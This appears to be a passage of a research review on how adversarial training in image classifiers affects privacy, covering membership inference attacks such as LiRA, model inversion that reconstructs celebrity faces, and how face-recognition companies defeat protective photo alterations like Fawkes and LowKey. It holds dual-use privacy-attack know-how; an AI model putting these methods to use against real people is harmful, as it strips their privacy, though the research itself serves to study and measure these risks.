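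Hayes then trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 at the standard perturbation budget of 8/255. With 200 to 500 training images, robust networks leaked less than ordinary ones. As the training set grew, leakage fell faster in the ordinary networks, and on the full dataset the robust networks leaked more. Training sets of a few hundred images are too small to be useful to most developers, because the resulting networks are inaccurate. Even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network in Song and colleagues' experiment reached only 71.80% clean accuracy.

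### Results from stronger attacks

The accuracy of a membership attack is an average over all records, so it can hide serious harm to a few people. An attack might identify one member in a thousand with certainty and guess at random on everyone else. Its accuracy would be barely above 50%, but the people it identified would have lost their privacy completely. Researchers therefore now report how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging only a small share of non-members, typically 0.1%. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) add in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* that this measure fits European data protection law, which considers whether someone is reasonably likely to be able to single a person out.

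The strongest attack by this measure is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without it, and converts each model's confidence p in the correct label to log(p/(1 − p)). The attacker then fits one bell curve to the values from models trained with the record and another to the values from models trained without it, and checks which curve better matches the target model's output. This corrects for how difficult the record is to classify. A confidence of 80% on a strange picture of a camel may be strong evidence of membership if models trained without the picture give it 10%, while 99% on an easy picture may not be evidence of membership at all.

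Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, compared attacks on ordinary CIFAR-100 networks. A loss threshold, which ranks records in the same order as confidence in the correct label, was right 75.48% of the time. But when limited to wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members, it found only 0.14% of members, while random guessing would find 0.1%. LiRA was right 80.31% of the time and found 25.71% of members at the same limit. The attack Song and colleagues mostly used was therefore nearly useless for reliably identifying individual members, and Li and colleagues suspected that conclusions drawn from it were misleading.

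They used LiRA to repeat the comparison between ordinary and robust training. They trained 128 networks per method, each on a random half of 60,000 images. Two of the methods add adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains the network to keep its loss low even when its weights shift slightly.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | CIFAR-10, members found | CIFAR-100, robust accuracy | CIFAR-100, members found |
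|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 8.20% | 0% | 34.17% |
| PGD adversarial training | 38.8% | 23.78% | 16.9% | 68.63% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 17.88% | 19.7% | 60.23% |
| PGD with AWP | 45.9% | 10.58% | 23.9% | 39.92% |
| TRADES with AWP | 48.8% | 12.43% | 23.3% | 57.51% |

The main result of 2019 holds. All four robust methods leaked more than ordinary training on both datasets and on a collection of house-number photographs. In a test on CIFAR-10 with about 30,000 members and 30,000 non-members, LiRA identified about 7,100 members of the PGD-trained network's training set and 2,500 of the ordinary network's, with about 30 false alarms in each case.

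Li and colleagues trace the increase to memorisation. They define an image's memorisation score as how much more likely a network is to label the image correctly if it was trained on that image as well as the rest of the data. Ordinary networks memorise mainly odd images, because they can label typical ones correctly without having seen them. Adversarial training raised the scores of many images that ordinary networks had not memorised. For example, it made the network's confidence on an easy photograph of a raccoon depend on whether that photograph was in the training set. It made little difference for an unusual picture of a camel, which was already easy to identify as training data. Adversarial training therefore extends the risk to people with typical records, who would have been fairly safe under ordinary training.

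However, the most robust networks in the table are not the ones that leak most. On both datasets, adding AWP to PGD training made the network more robust and reduced the leak. On CIFAR-10, the network also fit its training images less closely, with clean accuracy on them falling from 99.2% to 93.2%, but lost no accuracy on test images. Part of the leak from standard PGD training may therefore result from robust overfitting. Li and colleagues trained every network for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and cut the learning rate after 75, and Rice and colleagues saw robust overfitting begin after this kind of cut. For a given training method, a larger perturbation budget still tended to increase the leak, at least up to 8/255.

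In December 2024, *DeMem* (Luo and Li, 2024) ran LiRA on a larger network, ResNet-50, after PGD adversarial training. The attack identified 20.29% of members on CIFAR-10 and 67.23% on CIFAR-100, close to the earlier figures. Searches found no re-test on robust networks from 2025 or 2026. Dodd and colleagues tested ordinary image classifiers and the language model GPT-2, and Jebreel and Sánchez also tested no adversarially trained networks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which is mainly about reconstructing training images, still relies on the 2019 and 2020 papers for the link between robustness and membership.

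Jebreel and Sánchez give reasons to think LiRA's results overstate the practical danger. One is that most tests use equal numbers of members and non-members, but members are usually rare in practice. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 records, of which 1,000 are members, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the non-members, or 99 records. At the rates Li and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the attack would also correctly flag 238 members of the PGD-trained network's training set and 82 of the ordinary network's. Members would therefore make up 71% of the flagged records for the robust network and 45% for the ordinary one. Adversarial training makes each flag more credible, but many would still be wrong.

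The other reason is that a real attacker cannot set the threshold by looking at the target model's own training data. Jebreel and Sánchez set it using shadow models, aiming to flag 0.001% of non-members. On well-regularised CIFAR-10 networks, the actual rate averaged 0.033%. If 1% of records were members, about two-thirds of the flagged records would be members. A robust network might be easier to attack than these, since it separates members from non-members more clearly, but nobody appears to have run this test on one.

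### Data augmentation and membership leakage

Data augmentation also teaches a network invariance, but early attacks suggested that it reduces leakage rather than increases it. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) reports an attack on CIFAR-100 networks that was right 97.5% of the time without augmentation, 89.3% with simple augmentation and 71.0% with random augmentation. But *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) had already shown that some of the apparent protection came from weak attacks. Attacks that also used augmented copies of each record did better, and for some kinds of augmentation they did better against augmented networks than earlier attacks had done against networks trained without augmentation.

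The share of training-set members that LiRA finds depends on the training technique. Li and colleagues added seven techniques, one at a time, to networks that already used random crops and flips. On CIFAR-10, blending pairs of images cut the share from 8.20% to 5.17%, while random noise and colour changes made almost no difference. Label smoothing, which trains the network toward slightly less certain labels, reduced the share on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 34.17% to 39.21% on CIFAR-100.

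Combining techniques works better. Jebreel and Sánchez added rotation, colour changes and patches cut from other images, and strengthened two standard measures against overfitting. The share of members LiRA found on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.27% to 2.72%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. When they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the share fell to 0.52%.

These studies seem to disagree about why augmentation helps. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that narrowing the gap between training and test performance consistently makes attacks less successful. Across augmentation methods on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that the accuracy gap correlated only weakly with LiRA's success (0.221), compared with 0.708 for a simple confidence attack. Jebreel and Sánchez offer a way to reconcile these findings. Their baseline network had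 a small accuracy gap, with 99.94% accuracy on training images and 93.63% on test images, but its average loss was 71 times as high on test images. The combined techniques cut that ratio to 1.88. A network can classify nearly all new images correctly but with much less confidence than it has on training images, and an attacker who sees its confidence can use that difference to infer which images it was trained on.

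Data augmentation and adversarial training both train a network to give the same answer on altered images, so invariance alone does not explain the leak. Random crops and colour changes make it harder for a network to fit the exact training images, and what the network learns from these changes usually applies to new images too. The stability that PGD training produces applies much less well to new images.

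### Ways to reduce the leak

Song and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw class scores by a number T greater than 1 before converting them to probabilities. The class with the highest score stays the same, so classification accuracy does not change, but all the network's predictions look less confident. On the robust face and clothing networks, attack accuracy fell as T increased. The protection is limited because the network still contains the same information. An attacker who knows T and sees precise probabilities for every class can reverse the calculation.

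Regularisation instead adds a term to the training loss that makes the network's raw scores for attacked images resemble its scores for unchanged ones. This made the networks for both faces and clothing more robust and more private. On faces, robust accuracy on new images rose from 77.63% to 88.52%, and attack accuracy fell from 68.83% to 63.14%. On clothing, robust accuracy rose from 68.06% to 78.65%, and attack accuracy fell from 64.49% to 51.49%, close to random guessing. Clean accuracy fell by about two points on faces and four on clothing. But the regularised face network still had more than twice the membership advantage of an ordinary one.

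Luo and Li tried to protect the records most at risk. A network tends to memorise records with unusually high losses, so they penalised the variation in loss within each batch of training images. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of members LiRA found from 20.29% to 12.39% and lowered both clean and robust accuracy by about one point. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change a trained model, lowers accuracy far more. On CIFAR-100, however, the penalty reduced the share only from 67.23% to 64.65%.

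Nobody has proved that a useful robust network must leak more than an ordinary one. Song and colleagues (2019) and Strobel and Shokri (2022) both left the question open. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with AWP came closest to removing the difference. The LiRA attack identified 10.58% of training members with AWP, compared with 8.20% for ordinary training. The standard deviation across individual AWP networks was 3.48 points, which is larger than the 2.38-point gap.

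## Are training images easier to reconstruct from robust models?

Model inversion attacks use a trained model to reconstruct recognisable images of the people or classes in its training data. Adversarial training probably makes these images look more like the real people, but the size of the effect depends on the software used to measure the likeness. For one robust network, the standard software matched 43% of the reconstructed faces to the right person, while a second program matched 90% of the same faces. The attacks that produced these faces need full access to the model, which many attackers would not have.

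### How model inversion works

Model inversion starts from a label, rather than from a record as in membership inference. For example, given one person's label in a face-recognition network, the attacker tries to find out what that person looks like. The simplest method starts with a blank grey image and changes its pixels step by step to raise the network's score for the label. Each step resembles a step of PGD, except that the attacker raises the score of a chosen class and has no perturbation budget.

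This method had little success at first. According to *Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019), it recovered faces from a simple model trained on 400 greyscale photographs, but only for people whose pose barely varied. It produced nothing recognisable from a larger network trained on CIFAR-10.

Later attacks search only among realistic pictures. The attacker takes an image generator G, which is a network that turns a list of numbers z into a picture, and looks for the list whose picture gets the highest score. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, give a general form of the search, which amounts to:

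> minimise over z: −log P(y | G(z)) + λ · (penalty for unrealistic pictures)

P(y | G(z)) is the probability the attacked network assigns to person y when shown the generated picture, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With a face generator, nearly every candidate is a plausible face, and the attacker keeps the one the network most strongly identifies as y.

These attacks rest on strong assumptions. The attacker needs the network's weights to compute gradients, a good image generator, and outside photographs that resemble the private ones. Most of the experiments below use the Plug & Play attack from 2022. Its generator was trained on FFHQ, a public collection of faces that shares no people with the private data. Some attacks need only a model's outputs, but researchers have tested them mainly on low-resolution images.

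The attack usually produces a general likeness of a person, not a copy of a particular photograph. Removing one photograph of that person from the training set might barely change the likeness, so a network could resist membership inference and still reveal the person's face.

Researchers normally score the attack with an evaluator, a separate network trained on the same private photographs. An attempt succeeds if the evaluator's top prediction is the person the attacker targeted, and the reconstruction rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Another measure uses FaceNet, a face-recognition network that represents each face as a point in space, to compute the distance between the reconstruction and the closest real photograph of the person. A smaller distance means a better likeness.

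### Why visible features help the attacker

A robust feature, unlike a non-robust one, still predicts the label after any change within the perturbation budget. In a photograph of a face, jaw shape might be a robust feature and faint skin texture a non-robust one. Ordinary networks learn both kinds.

An attacker can try to reconstruct a person's face by changing an image to raise the network's score for that person. In an ordinary network, small changes to non-robust features have a large effect on the score, so the search tends to add faint patterns and can end with a very high score for an image that doesn't look like anyone. Adversarial training makes the network respond much less to these patterns, so the attacker has to change visible features, such as the eyes and mouth.

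In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, an attacker can maximise an ordinary classifier's score by changing only the faint features. A robust classifier uses only the reliable feature, so an attacker who maximises its score recovers that feature.

### The first experiments on robust networks

Mejia and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks, two ordinary and one adversarially trained with a budget of 10/255. The simple attack produced clearer pictures from the adversarially trained network than from the ordinary ones, each focused on a single animal or vehicle. The pictures from the ordinary networks were sharp lines and checker patterns with at most a hint of the class.

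The ordinary network with the same design as the robust one classified the image as a bird within 3 steps of the search, while the robust network took 1,136. This suggests that an ordinary network has adversarial examples close to almost any starting image. After many more steps, the ordinary network's raw score for "bird" reached 150, compared with an average of 11 on training images. The robust network's score reached 44, compared with an average of 7. Both scores were well above those typical of real photographs, and even the clearer pictures exaggerated the features of the class.

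Two more elaborate attacks did not remove the difference. The first worked from coarse to fine resolution, which improved the pictures from ordinary networks but often added extra wheels, antlers or heads. It had little effect on the robust network's pictures. The second trained a generator on outside images. When it attacked ordinary networks, the generator learned to fool them with a little noise, and its pictures reflected the outside images more than the private ones.

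Mejia and colleagues judged most of these results by eye. To compare the networks numerically, they used each network's own features to find the training image closest to each reconstruction, then measured the distance between the two pictures. The average distance was 82.4 for the robust network, 97.1 for the ordinary network of the same design and 132.5 for the other ordinary network. This is weak evidence because they used different features to choose the closest images for each network, and they had only one fully trained robust network.

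The harm was also hypothetical, because a typical picture of a bird doesn't reveal anyone's private information. The reconstructions showed backgrounds that most images in a class share, such as water behind ships, but logos on planes and advertisements on trucks came out as blurred lines. The researchers acknowledged that they could not yet tell whether an attack had extracted a specific training image or a trend in the class.

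### Rebuilding a picture from its representation

Robust networks are also easier to invert in another sense. Before a network chooses a label, it converts the picture into a list of numbers called a representation. In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2021), Terzi, Achille and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until its representation matched that of a chosen picture. With a robust network, the result resembles the chosen picture. Earlier work had found the same even for pictures unlike those in the training set.

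To reconstruct a picture, this attacker needs that picture's representation. The method could therefore threaten a system that stores or shares representations instead of photographs, but it does not extract training data from the model alone.

The result seems to conflict with the idea that robust networks ignore details. Terzi and colleagues explain it by distinguishing the information in a representation from the information the classifier can use. Training on random batches of images adds noise to a network's weights, and the classifier can't make much use of details that this noise would destroy. To show what the classifier uses, they added similar noise to the weights of a trained network and reconstructed images from the noisy representations. They also showed mathematically that adversarial training reduces the usable information. The other details remain in the representation, and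 an attacker can still recover them.

The same noise can even help with the inversion. When the researchers added it once, at the start of the search, the search took about 200 steps instead of 8,000 and produced better pictures.

### Memorisation as an explanation

By 2026, attacks that used image generators could reconstruct faces from ordinary networks too. A face generator cannot produce most noise patterns, so the search avoids many of the adversarial examples that defeated the 2019 attacks. A common explanation for why some networks leak more than others was that the leakier ones store too much information about their training images, and several privacy defences try to reduce that information.

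Torp, Smith and Breuer, of Dartmouth College, dispute this explanation in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. They report three experiments on networks that recognise the 530 celebrities in FaceScrub, a standard collection of photographs. The figures here are for ResNet-152, a large standard network.

The first experiment used HSIC, a statistic that measures how strongly a network's internal values depend on its input. A defence called TL-DMI, which trains only the later layers on the private photographs, cut the reconstruction rate from 88.2% to 19.0%, but HSIC hardly changed, staying between 71 and 73 at all four points measured in the network. The researchers then adjusted another defence, BiDO, until HSIC fell below 10 at three of the four points, and the reconstruction rate was still 81.5%. HSIC stayed at about 72 at the fourth point, closest to the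 output, so the experiment does not rule out that information stored there helps reconstruction.

In the second experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training photographs. A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorising the photographs. The network trained on them reproduced 99.6% of its training labels but labelled only 0.1% of new photographs correctly. The attack failed, with an average FaceNet distance of 1.249, compared with 0.768 for a network trained on the true labels. Memorisation alone is therefore not enough for the attack to work. However, shuffling also puts photographs of many different people under each label, so there is no common face for the attack to find.

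The third experiment is more persuasive. The researchers deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training photograph, leaving about 1,100 of the original 50,176, and trained a network on what remained. It classified 91.0% of new photographs correctly, and the attack succeeded 59.2% of the time. For comparison, they stopped training an ordinary network early, at about the same accuracy (91.7%), and the attack on it succeeded 63.4% of the time.

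The network could not have memorised the deleted pixels, because they were never in its training data. The generator filled them in, since it always produces a complete face and needs only enough guidance to produce the right one. Some mathematical privacy guarantees would count the deleted pixels as perfectly protected, because they assume the attacker has no outside knowledge of what faces look like.

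### Predicting leakage from robust accuracy

Torp and colleagues argue that leakage depends on which features a network uses. They tested this by comparing reconstruction rates with robust accuracy for 18 networks. Some were undefended and the rest had one of three privacy defences (TL-DMI, BiDO or MID). The networks recognised people from FaceScrub or CelebA, both collections of celebrity photographs.

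The usual budget of 8/255 could not separate the networks, because almost all of them had a robust accuracy of 0%. The researchers therefore used budgets of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the largest of these is less than one of the 256 levels of brightness in an ordinary image file. The linear version of their formula is:

> reconstruction rate = b₀ + b₁ · (clean accuracy) + b₂ · (robust accuracy at 0.0025) + b₃ · (robust accuracy at 0.0005) + b₄ · (robust accuracy at 0.00001)

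The linear formula had an R² of 0.934, where 1 is a perfect fit. A version designed for percentages reached 0.952, and its predictions were off by about 4 percentage points on average. Clean accuracy barely improved the predictions once the formula included robust accuracy.

On the FaceScrub ResNet-152, the TL-DMI defence cut the reconstruction rate by about 69 percentage points, but robust accuracy at the 0.0005 budget fell from 89.9% to 0%. The defence appears to make faces harder to reconstruct by shifting the network toward features that people cannot see and that an adversarial attack can easily reverse.

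The close fit calls for some caution because the formula has five adjustable numbers and was fitted to only 18 networks, which came from a few training methods. None of the networks was adversarially trained, so the formula had not yet been tested on the kind that matters most for this question.

### Adversarial training in reverse

A correlation cannot show that robustness causes leakage, so Torp and colleagues also changed the features directly. Suppose a photograph shows actor A, and the program finds a tiny change that makes the network answer "actor B". Adversarial training would keep the label A and train the network to ignore the change. The reversed method trains the network to answer "actor B":

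> minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · (the minimum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y′)) ]

Here y is actor A and y′ is actor B, whom the program picks at random. The first term keeps the network accurate on unchanged photographs. The second trains it to respond to patterns too faint for people to see, and λ sets the balance between them.

The researchers trained ten ResNet-152 networks and randomly assigned five of them to the reversed method. The attack succeeded 84% of the time on the ordinary networks and 6.5% of the time on the reversed ones. The main reversed network had a clean accuracy of 93.9%, slightly below the 95.8% of an undefended network. But changes to an image of at most 0.00001, too small for an ordinary image file to store, cut its accuracy to 11.9%.

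Because the assignment was random, the change in training almost certainly caused the reconstruction rate to fall. This supports the idea that visible features help the attacker, but it does not show that ordinary adversarial training increases leakage, because neither group of networks received it.

### Why adversarially trained networks looked safe

In a second paper, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) applied the earlier formula to 32 networks it had not been fitted to. These included networks that used five newer privacy defences, a data augmentation method called MixUp, or adversarial training at two budgets for each collection of faces. The formula's R² fell to 0.317. Its predictions were among the least accurate for the adversarially trained networks, which seemed to leak far less than the formula predicted from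 their robustness.

One possible reason for the low leakage was a weak attack. The Plug & Play attack has fixed settings, and a defence can disrupt its search without removing the information needed to reconstruct the images. Smith and colleagues replaced the attack's loss and increased its learning rate tenfold. On the FaceScrub ResNet-152 networks, the reconstruction rate for NegLS, a defence that makes the network overconfident, rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, had also seemed to protect people, but its rate rose from 48.8% to 90.6%. The network trained with the reversed method stayed at 5.8%, which suggests that its low leakage was not just due to the original attack's weakness.

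However, the adapted attacks did not explain the results for adversarial training. The rate rose from 43.0% to 63.2% for a FaceScrub network trained at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), but it also rose for the undefended network, from 82.3% to 96.9%.

A better explanation is that the standard evaluator is an ordinary network, so it identifies people partly by non-robust features. A picture reconstructed from a robust network may show the right face but lack the faint patterns that the evaluator uses, and the evaluator then counts a good likeness as a failure. It may also count a poor likeness from an ordinary network as a success, because the picture can contain the right patterns even when the face looks wrong.

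Smith and colleagues therefore trained a second evaluator adversarially and used it to re-score the same saved pictures. The reconstruction rate rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for the network trained at 0.031 and fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended network.

With both the adapted attacks and the robust evaluator, the formula's R² on the 32 networks recovered to 0.740. The table shows how much each change contributed. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that weights large mistakes more heavily.

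| Formula and measurements | R² on the 32 networks | Error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original coefficients, standard attack and evaluator | 0.317 | 34.3 |
| Refitted, standard attack and evaluator | 0.598 | 28.1 |
| Refitted, adapted attacks | 0.655 | 20.5 |
| Refitted, robust evaluator | 0.701 | 16.4 |
| Refitted, adapted attacks and robust evaluator | 0.740 | 15.6 |

About two-thirds of the recovery came from refitting the formula on a slightly different set of 16 networks, before any change to the attack or the evaluator. Each network had one of the same three defences or none, but DenseNet-169, another standard design, replaced the smaller ResNet-18. The better measurements raised R² from 0.598 to 0.740 and cut the error by almost half. Robust accuracy is therefore a useful predictor for types of network outside the original study, though much less precise than the first result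 suggested.

Smith and colleagues also looked for a mechanism behind the leakage. The attack can change a picture only in ways that the generator can draw, so a network's gradient helps the attacker most when it points in those directions. They scored this alignment from 0 to 1. On FaceScrub, the undefended ResNet-152 scored 0.144 and the two adversarially trained ones scored 0.420 and 0.393. Plots of the robust networks' gradients showed the outlines of eyes, noses and mouths. But the alignment score alone predicted leakage poorly across the 32 networks, with an R² of 0.085, so it can be only part of the explanation.

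### Do adversarially trained networks leak more than undefended ones?

The next table compares ResNet-152 networks under the standard Plug & Play attack. A higher reconstruction rate means more leakage, while a higher FaceNet distance means less.

| Collection and training | Rate, standard evaluator | Rate, robust evaluator | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
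| FaceScrub, adversarial, budget 0.01 | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| FaceScrub, adversarial, budget 0.031 | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |
| CelebA, undefended | 45.9% | 51.8% | 0.852 |
| CelebA, adversarial, budget 0.0025 | 41.5% | 71.3% | 0.822 |
| CelebA, adversarial, budget 0.01 | 26.6% | 73.4% | 0.887 |

Adversarially trained networks leak less than undefended ones according to the standard evaluator, but more according to the robust evaluator. Networks trained at the smaller budget leak slightly more than undefended ones when measured by FaceNet distance, and those trained at the larger budget leak slightly less.

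The two evaluators also disagree on other attacks. IF-GMI, a newer attack that gives the generator more freedom, had a reconstruction rate of 97.6% on the undefended FaceScrub network and 67.7% on the one trained at 0.031. With the robust evaluator, these rates were 75.4% and 97.5%. The adapted attacks gave the same pattern with one exception. On CelebA, one of them scored 70.0% on the more strongly trained DenseNet-169 and 75.9% on the undefended one, even with the robust evaluator. The FaceNet results are less consistent. On FaceScrub, the adapted attacks reached a distance of 0.712 on the undefended ResNet-152, which was smaller than on either adversarially trained network.

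Ho and colleagues found a reason to distrust the standard evaluator. They collected reconstructions from a FaceScrub network that did not resemble the person being targeted, yet a standard evaluator identified 89.04% of them as that person. When they gave it photographs of strangers, each assigned a random FaceScrub name, it matched only 0.94% to the assigned name. They conclude that many apparent successes are a kind of adversarial example in which the network's answer stays the same although the correct answer has changed. Such examples often fool other networks trained on the same data for the same task, including the evaluator.

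The standard evaluator therefore probably exaggerates leakage from ordinary networks. But the robust evaluator could also exaggerate leakage from adversarially trained networks, since it may share weaknesses with them. Smith and colleagues don't treat either evaluator as the truth. The robust one is probably closer to human judgement, because it depends more on features that people can see. Its results suggest that adversarial training does make faces easier to reconstruct, though the size of the increase is uncertain. Neither Dartmouth paper reports a test in which people judged the likenesses. The Dartmouth researchers also didn't use language models that can interpret images, which Ho and colleagues recommend as judges.

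### Faces, likenesses and a single research group

Nearly all the recent evidence comes from photographs of celebrities' faces. Faces suit this attack unusually well because they share a common structure and good face generators are easy to obtain. An attacker trying to reconstruct medical scans, for example, would need a generator for those scans, and the results might differ. Both Dartmouth papers limit their conclusions to high-resolution image classification.

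The recent attacks also recover the likeness of a class, so they show what a person looks like but not what a particular private photograph contained. There is some evidence that robust training exposes individual pictures in federated learning, where many users train one model together without sharing their data. *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (2022) describes an attack that uses adversarially trained models to reconstruct users' training images accurately, even when training batches are large. That attacker takes part in or observes training, while the attacks on FaceScrub and CelebA need only the finished network.

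The regression and the re-scored pictures come from the same three researchers. Their second paper reuses many of the trained networks from the first, so it is not an independent replication.

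## Does robustness defeat the image changes people use to avoid face recognition?

Some people slightly alter their photographs before posting them online so that face-recognition systems will not match them. These alterations are adversarial examples, so a network that is robust to them threatens these people's privacy. Robustness defeats the best-known tools for making such alterations. In a 2021 experiment, an ordinary recogniser misidentified protected people 55% to 77% of the time, but after further training on altered photographs it misidentified them no more often than anyone else. That training was simpler than adversarial training, and a company can also defeat the alterations by waiting for a better recogniser.

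### How a protective perturbation works

A face recogniser relies on a feature extractor f, which is a network that turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two pictures of the same person should have similar embeddings. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a benchmark of robustness in face recognition, give the usual comparison:

> distance(x, r) = ‖ f(x) − f(r) ‖²

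The system reports a match if the distance is below a threshold. When searching a database, it can instead return the name attached to the closest photograph.

A person who wants to avoid a match needs a small change δ that moves the embedding away from those of their other photographs. If r is another photograph of the same person and S is again the set of allowed changes, the tool tries to

> maximise over δ in S: ‖ f(x + δ) − f(r) ‖²

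Researchers call this dodging. They call the reverse impersonation, in which r is a photograph of the victim and the impostor makes the distance as small as possible.

People who alter a photograph to avoid face recognition rarely have access to the recogniser that will process it. The tool they use therefore computes the change on other recognisers, called surrogates. This can work because adversarial examples made for one network tend to fool others too.

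### Fawkes and LowKey

Some companies collect faces from the web on a large scale. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of PimEyes, which runs a searchable database of public photographs, and Clearview AI, which supplies facial data to governments. People can alter the photographs they post, but not those that a stalker or a security camera takes of them later.

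Fawkes and LowKey therefore target the database. They change a person's online photographs so that the embeddings stored under that person's name are misleading. When a camera later takes an unaltered picture of the person, its embedding should be closer to those of somebody else's photographs, so the system should return the wrong name. This is a form of data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a system learns from or searches.

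In July 2020, researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, software that people run on their own photographs. They promised "strong protection" against unauthorised recognition models. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021, when a major update (version 1.0) switched to a newer surrogate. LowKey followed in January 2021 as a web application that offered to "prevent your images from being used to track you". Its designers tested it against a demanding kind of search. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) reports that they checked whether the person came up as the first result or anywhere among the first 50.

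### Training a recogniser on protected photographs

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested LowKey and both versions of Fawkes at their strongest settings on FaceScrub, the celebrity photographs from the model inversion experiments. In each of 20 runs, one celebrity stood in for the user. The researchers altered 70% of that person's photographs and put them in the database, then tried to identify the person from the remaining, unaltered ones.

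The tools worked well against WebFace, an ordinary feature extractor, which misidentified protected people 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

The researchers then tested how a company could respond. Because the tools are public, a company can run them on any photographs. The researchers made altered copies of photographs of 265 other celebrities and trained the extractor further on both the originals and the copies, labelled with the correct names. This taught the extractor to give similar embeddings to the two versions of a face, even for people who were not in that training. Protected people now had an error rate no higher than the average user's. The result also held on a second collection of 150 public figures.

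Adversarial training recomputes the worst-case change for the current network at every step. With this method, the changes are fixed before training begins because people have already posted their photographs, so the company's task is much easier. The experiment does not completely separate the two methods, because the extractor came from the Fawkes software, and Fawkes's designers had already given it some adversarial training on other photographs. The first test probably used the same version, and if so, that training was not enough to defeat the tools.

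The company does not have to give up accuracy either. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined a robust recogniser with MagFace, a 2021 recogniser that correctly identified 96.6% of unaltered photographs. The system tried MagFace first and used the robust recogniser only when MagFace's confidence was low, which happened for fewer than 2% of unaltered photographs. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and still resisted the tools. If a person reviews the results, as in a police search, the system can show one candidate from each recogniser.

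A company can also detect altered photographs. The researchers trained a small network to distinguish them from originals, and it found 99.8% of the altered ones with almost no false alarms. A detector trained only on photographs altered by Fawkes also detected LowKey's changes with 99.4% accuracy. The company could then discard the altered photographs and keep any originals. Detection may also put the person at risk, since the police could take a particular interest in people who try to avoid recognition.

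### Photographs stay fixed while recognisers improve

The company can do even less and simply wait for a better recogniser. Once it has copied a photograph, it can apply any recogniser that appears later, and the person can no longer change the perturbation in that copy. The perturbation therefore has to fool every future recogniser for as long as the person's face stays recognisable. This can be a long time, since a system that has photographs of somebody at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30.

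Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two such tools, Fawkes and LowKey, against recognisers whose developers had taken no account of them. The original Fawkes fooled only WebFace, the surrogate model used to build it. Version 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on its own newer surrogate and worked against several established recognisers, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the researchers adapted from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and text and released in the same month as LowKey. That recogniser was 92% accurate on FaceScrub and still identified people protected by LowKey 84% of the time.

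The same decline occurs in ordinary image classification. The researchers altered ImageNet photographs to fool four networks from 2015, with a budget of 16/255. Another network from late 2015 correctly classified 8% of the altered photographs, compared with 76% of the originals. A network from 2020 correctly classified 57%, compared with 83% of the originals. The newer network only had to resist a fixed attack designed for networks five years older, rather than every possible attack.

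Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that people cannot answer better recognisers with better tools, because a new tool protects only new photographs. A company that can defeat an old tool can ignore newer photographs and rely on the ones it already has. They protected half of a person's photographs with the original Fawkes and half with version 1.0. The recogniser that version 1.0 had completely defeated now made errors only 6% of the time, because it could match new pictures to the half protected with the original Fawkes. Even one unprotected photograph in the database greatly reduced the protection. Most adults have unprotected photographs online from before 2020, so even a perfect tool would come too late for them.

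The experiments used tidy photo collections and only one protected person at a time, which may have made the company's task easier than it would be in practice. But a person counted as protected whenever the first result was wrong, and a police force might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates that includes the right person.

The argument also depends on whether the company or the person avoiding recognition acts last. Someone who wears specially patterned glasses in front of a camera acts after the company has chosen its recogniser, and can adapt to it. To identify the wearer, the company needs a recogniser that resists changes the company has not yet seen, which is the purpose of adversarial training.

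### What adversarially trained recognisers resist and what they give up

Yang and colleagues measured how much protection adversarial training removes when the person avoiding recognition has full access to the recogniser. They used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of whether a system can tell if two photographs show the same person. For each pair showing the same person, they searched for the smallest change to one photograph that would make the recogniser treat the two as different people. The table gives the median size of that change, counted in the 256 brightness levels of an image file, for recognisers trained with four common losses. The adversarial training used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

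| Training loss | Accuracy, ordinary training | Change needed to dodge | Accuracy, adversarial training | Change needed to dodge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 99.6% | 1.50 levels | 88.9% | 9.88 levels |
| AM-Softmax | 99.2% | 1.41 levels | 85.0% | 9.88 levels |
| CosFace | 99.7% | 1.78 levels | 86.2% | 9.83 levels |
| ArcFace | 99.7% | 1.72 levels | 87.7% | 9.89 levels |

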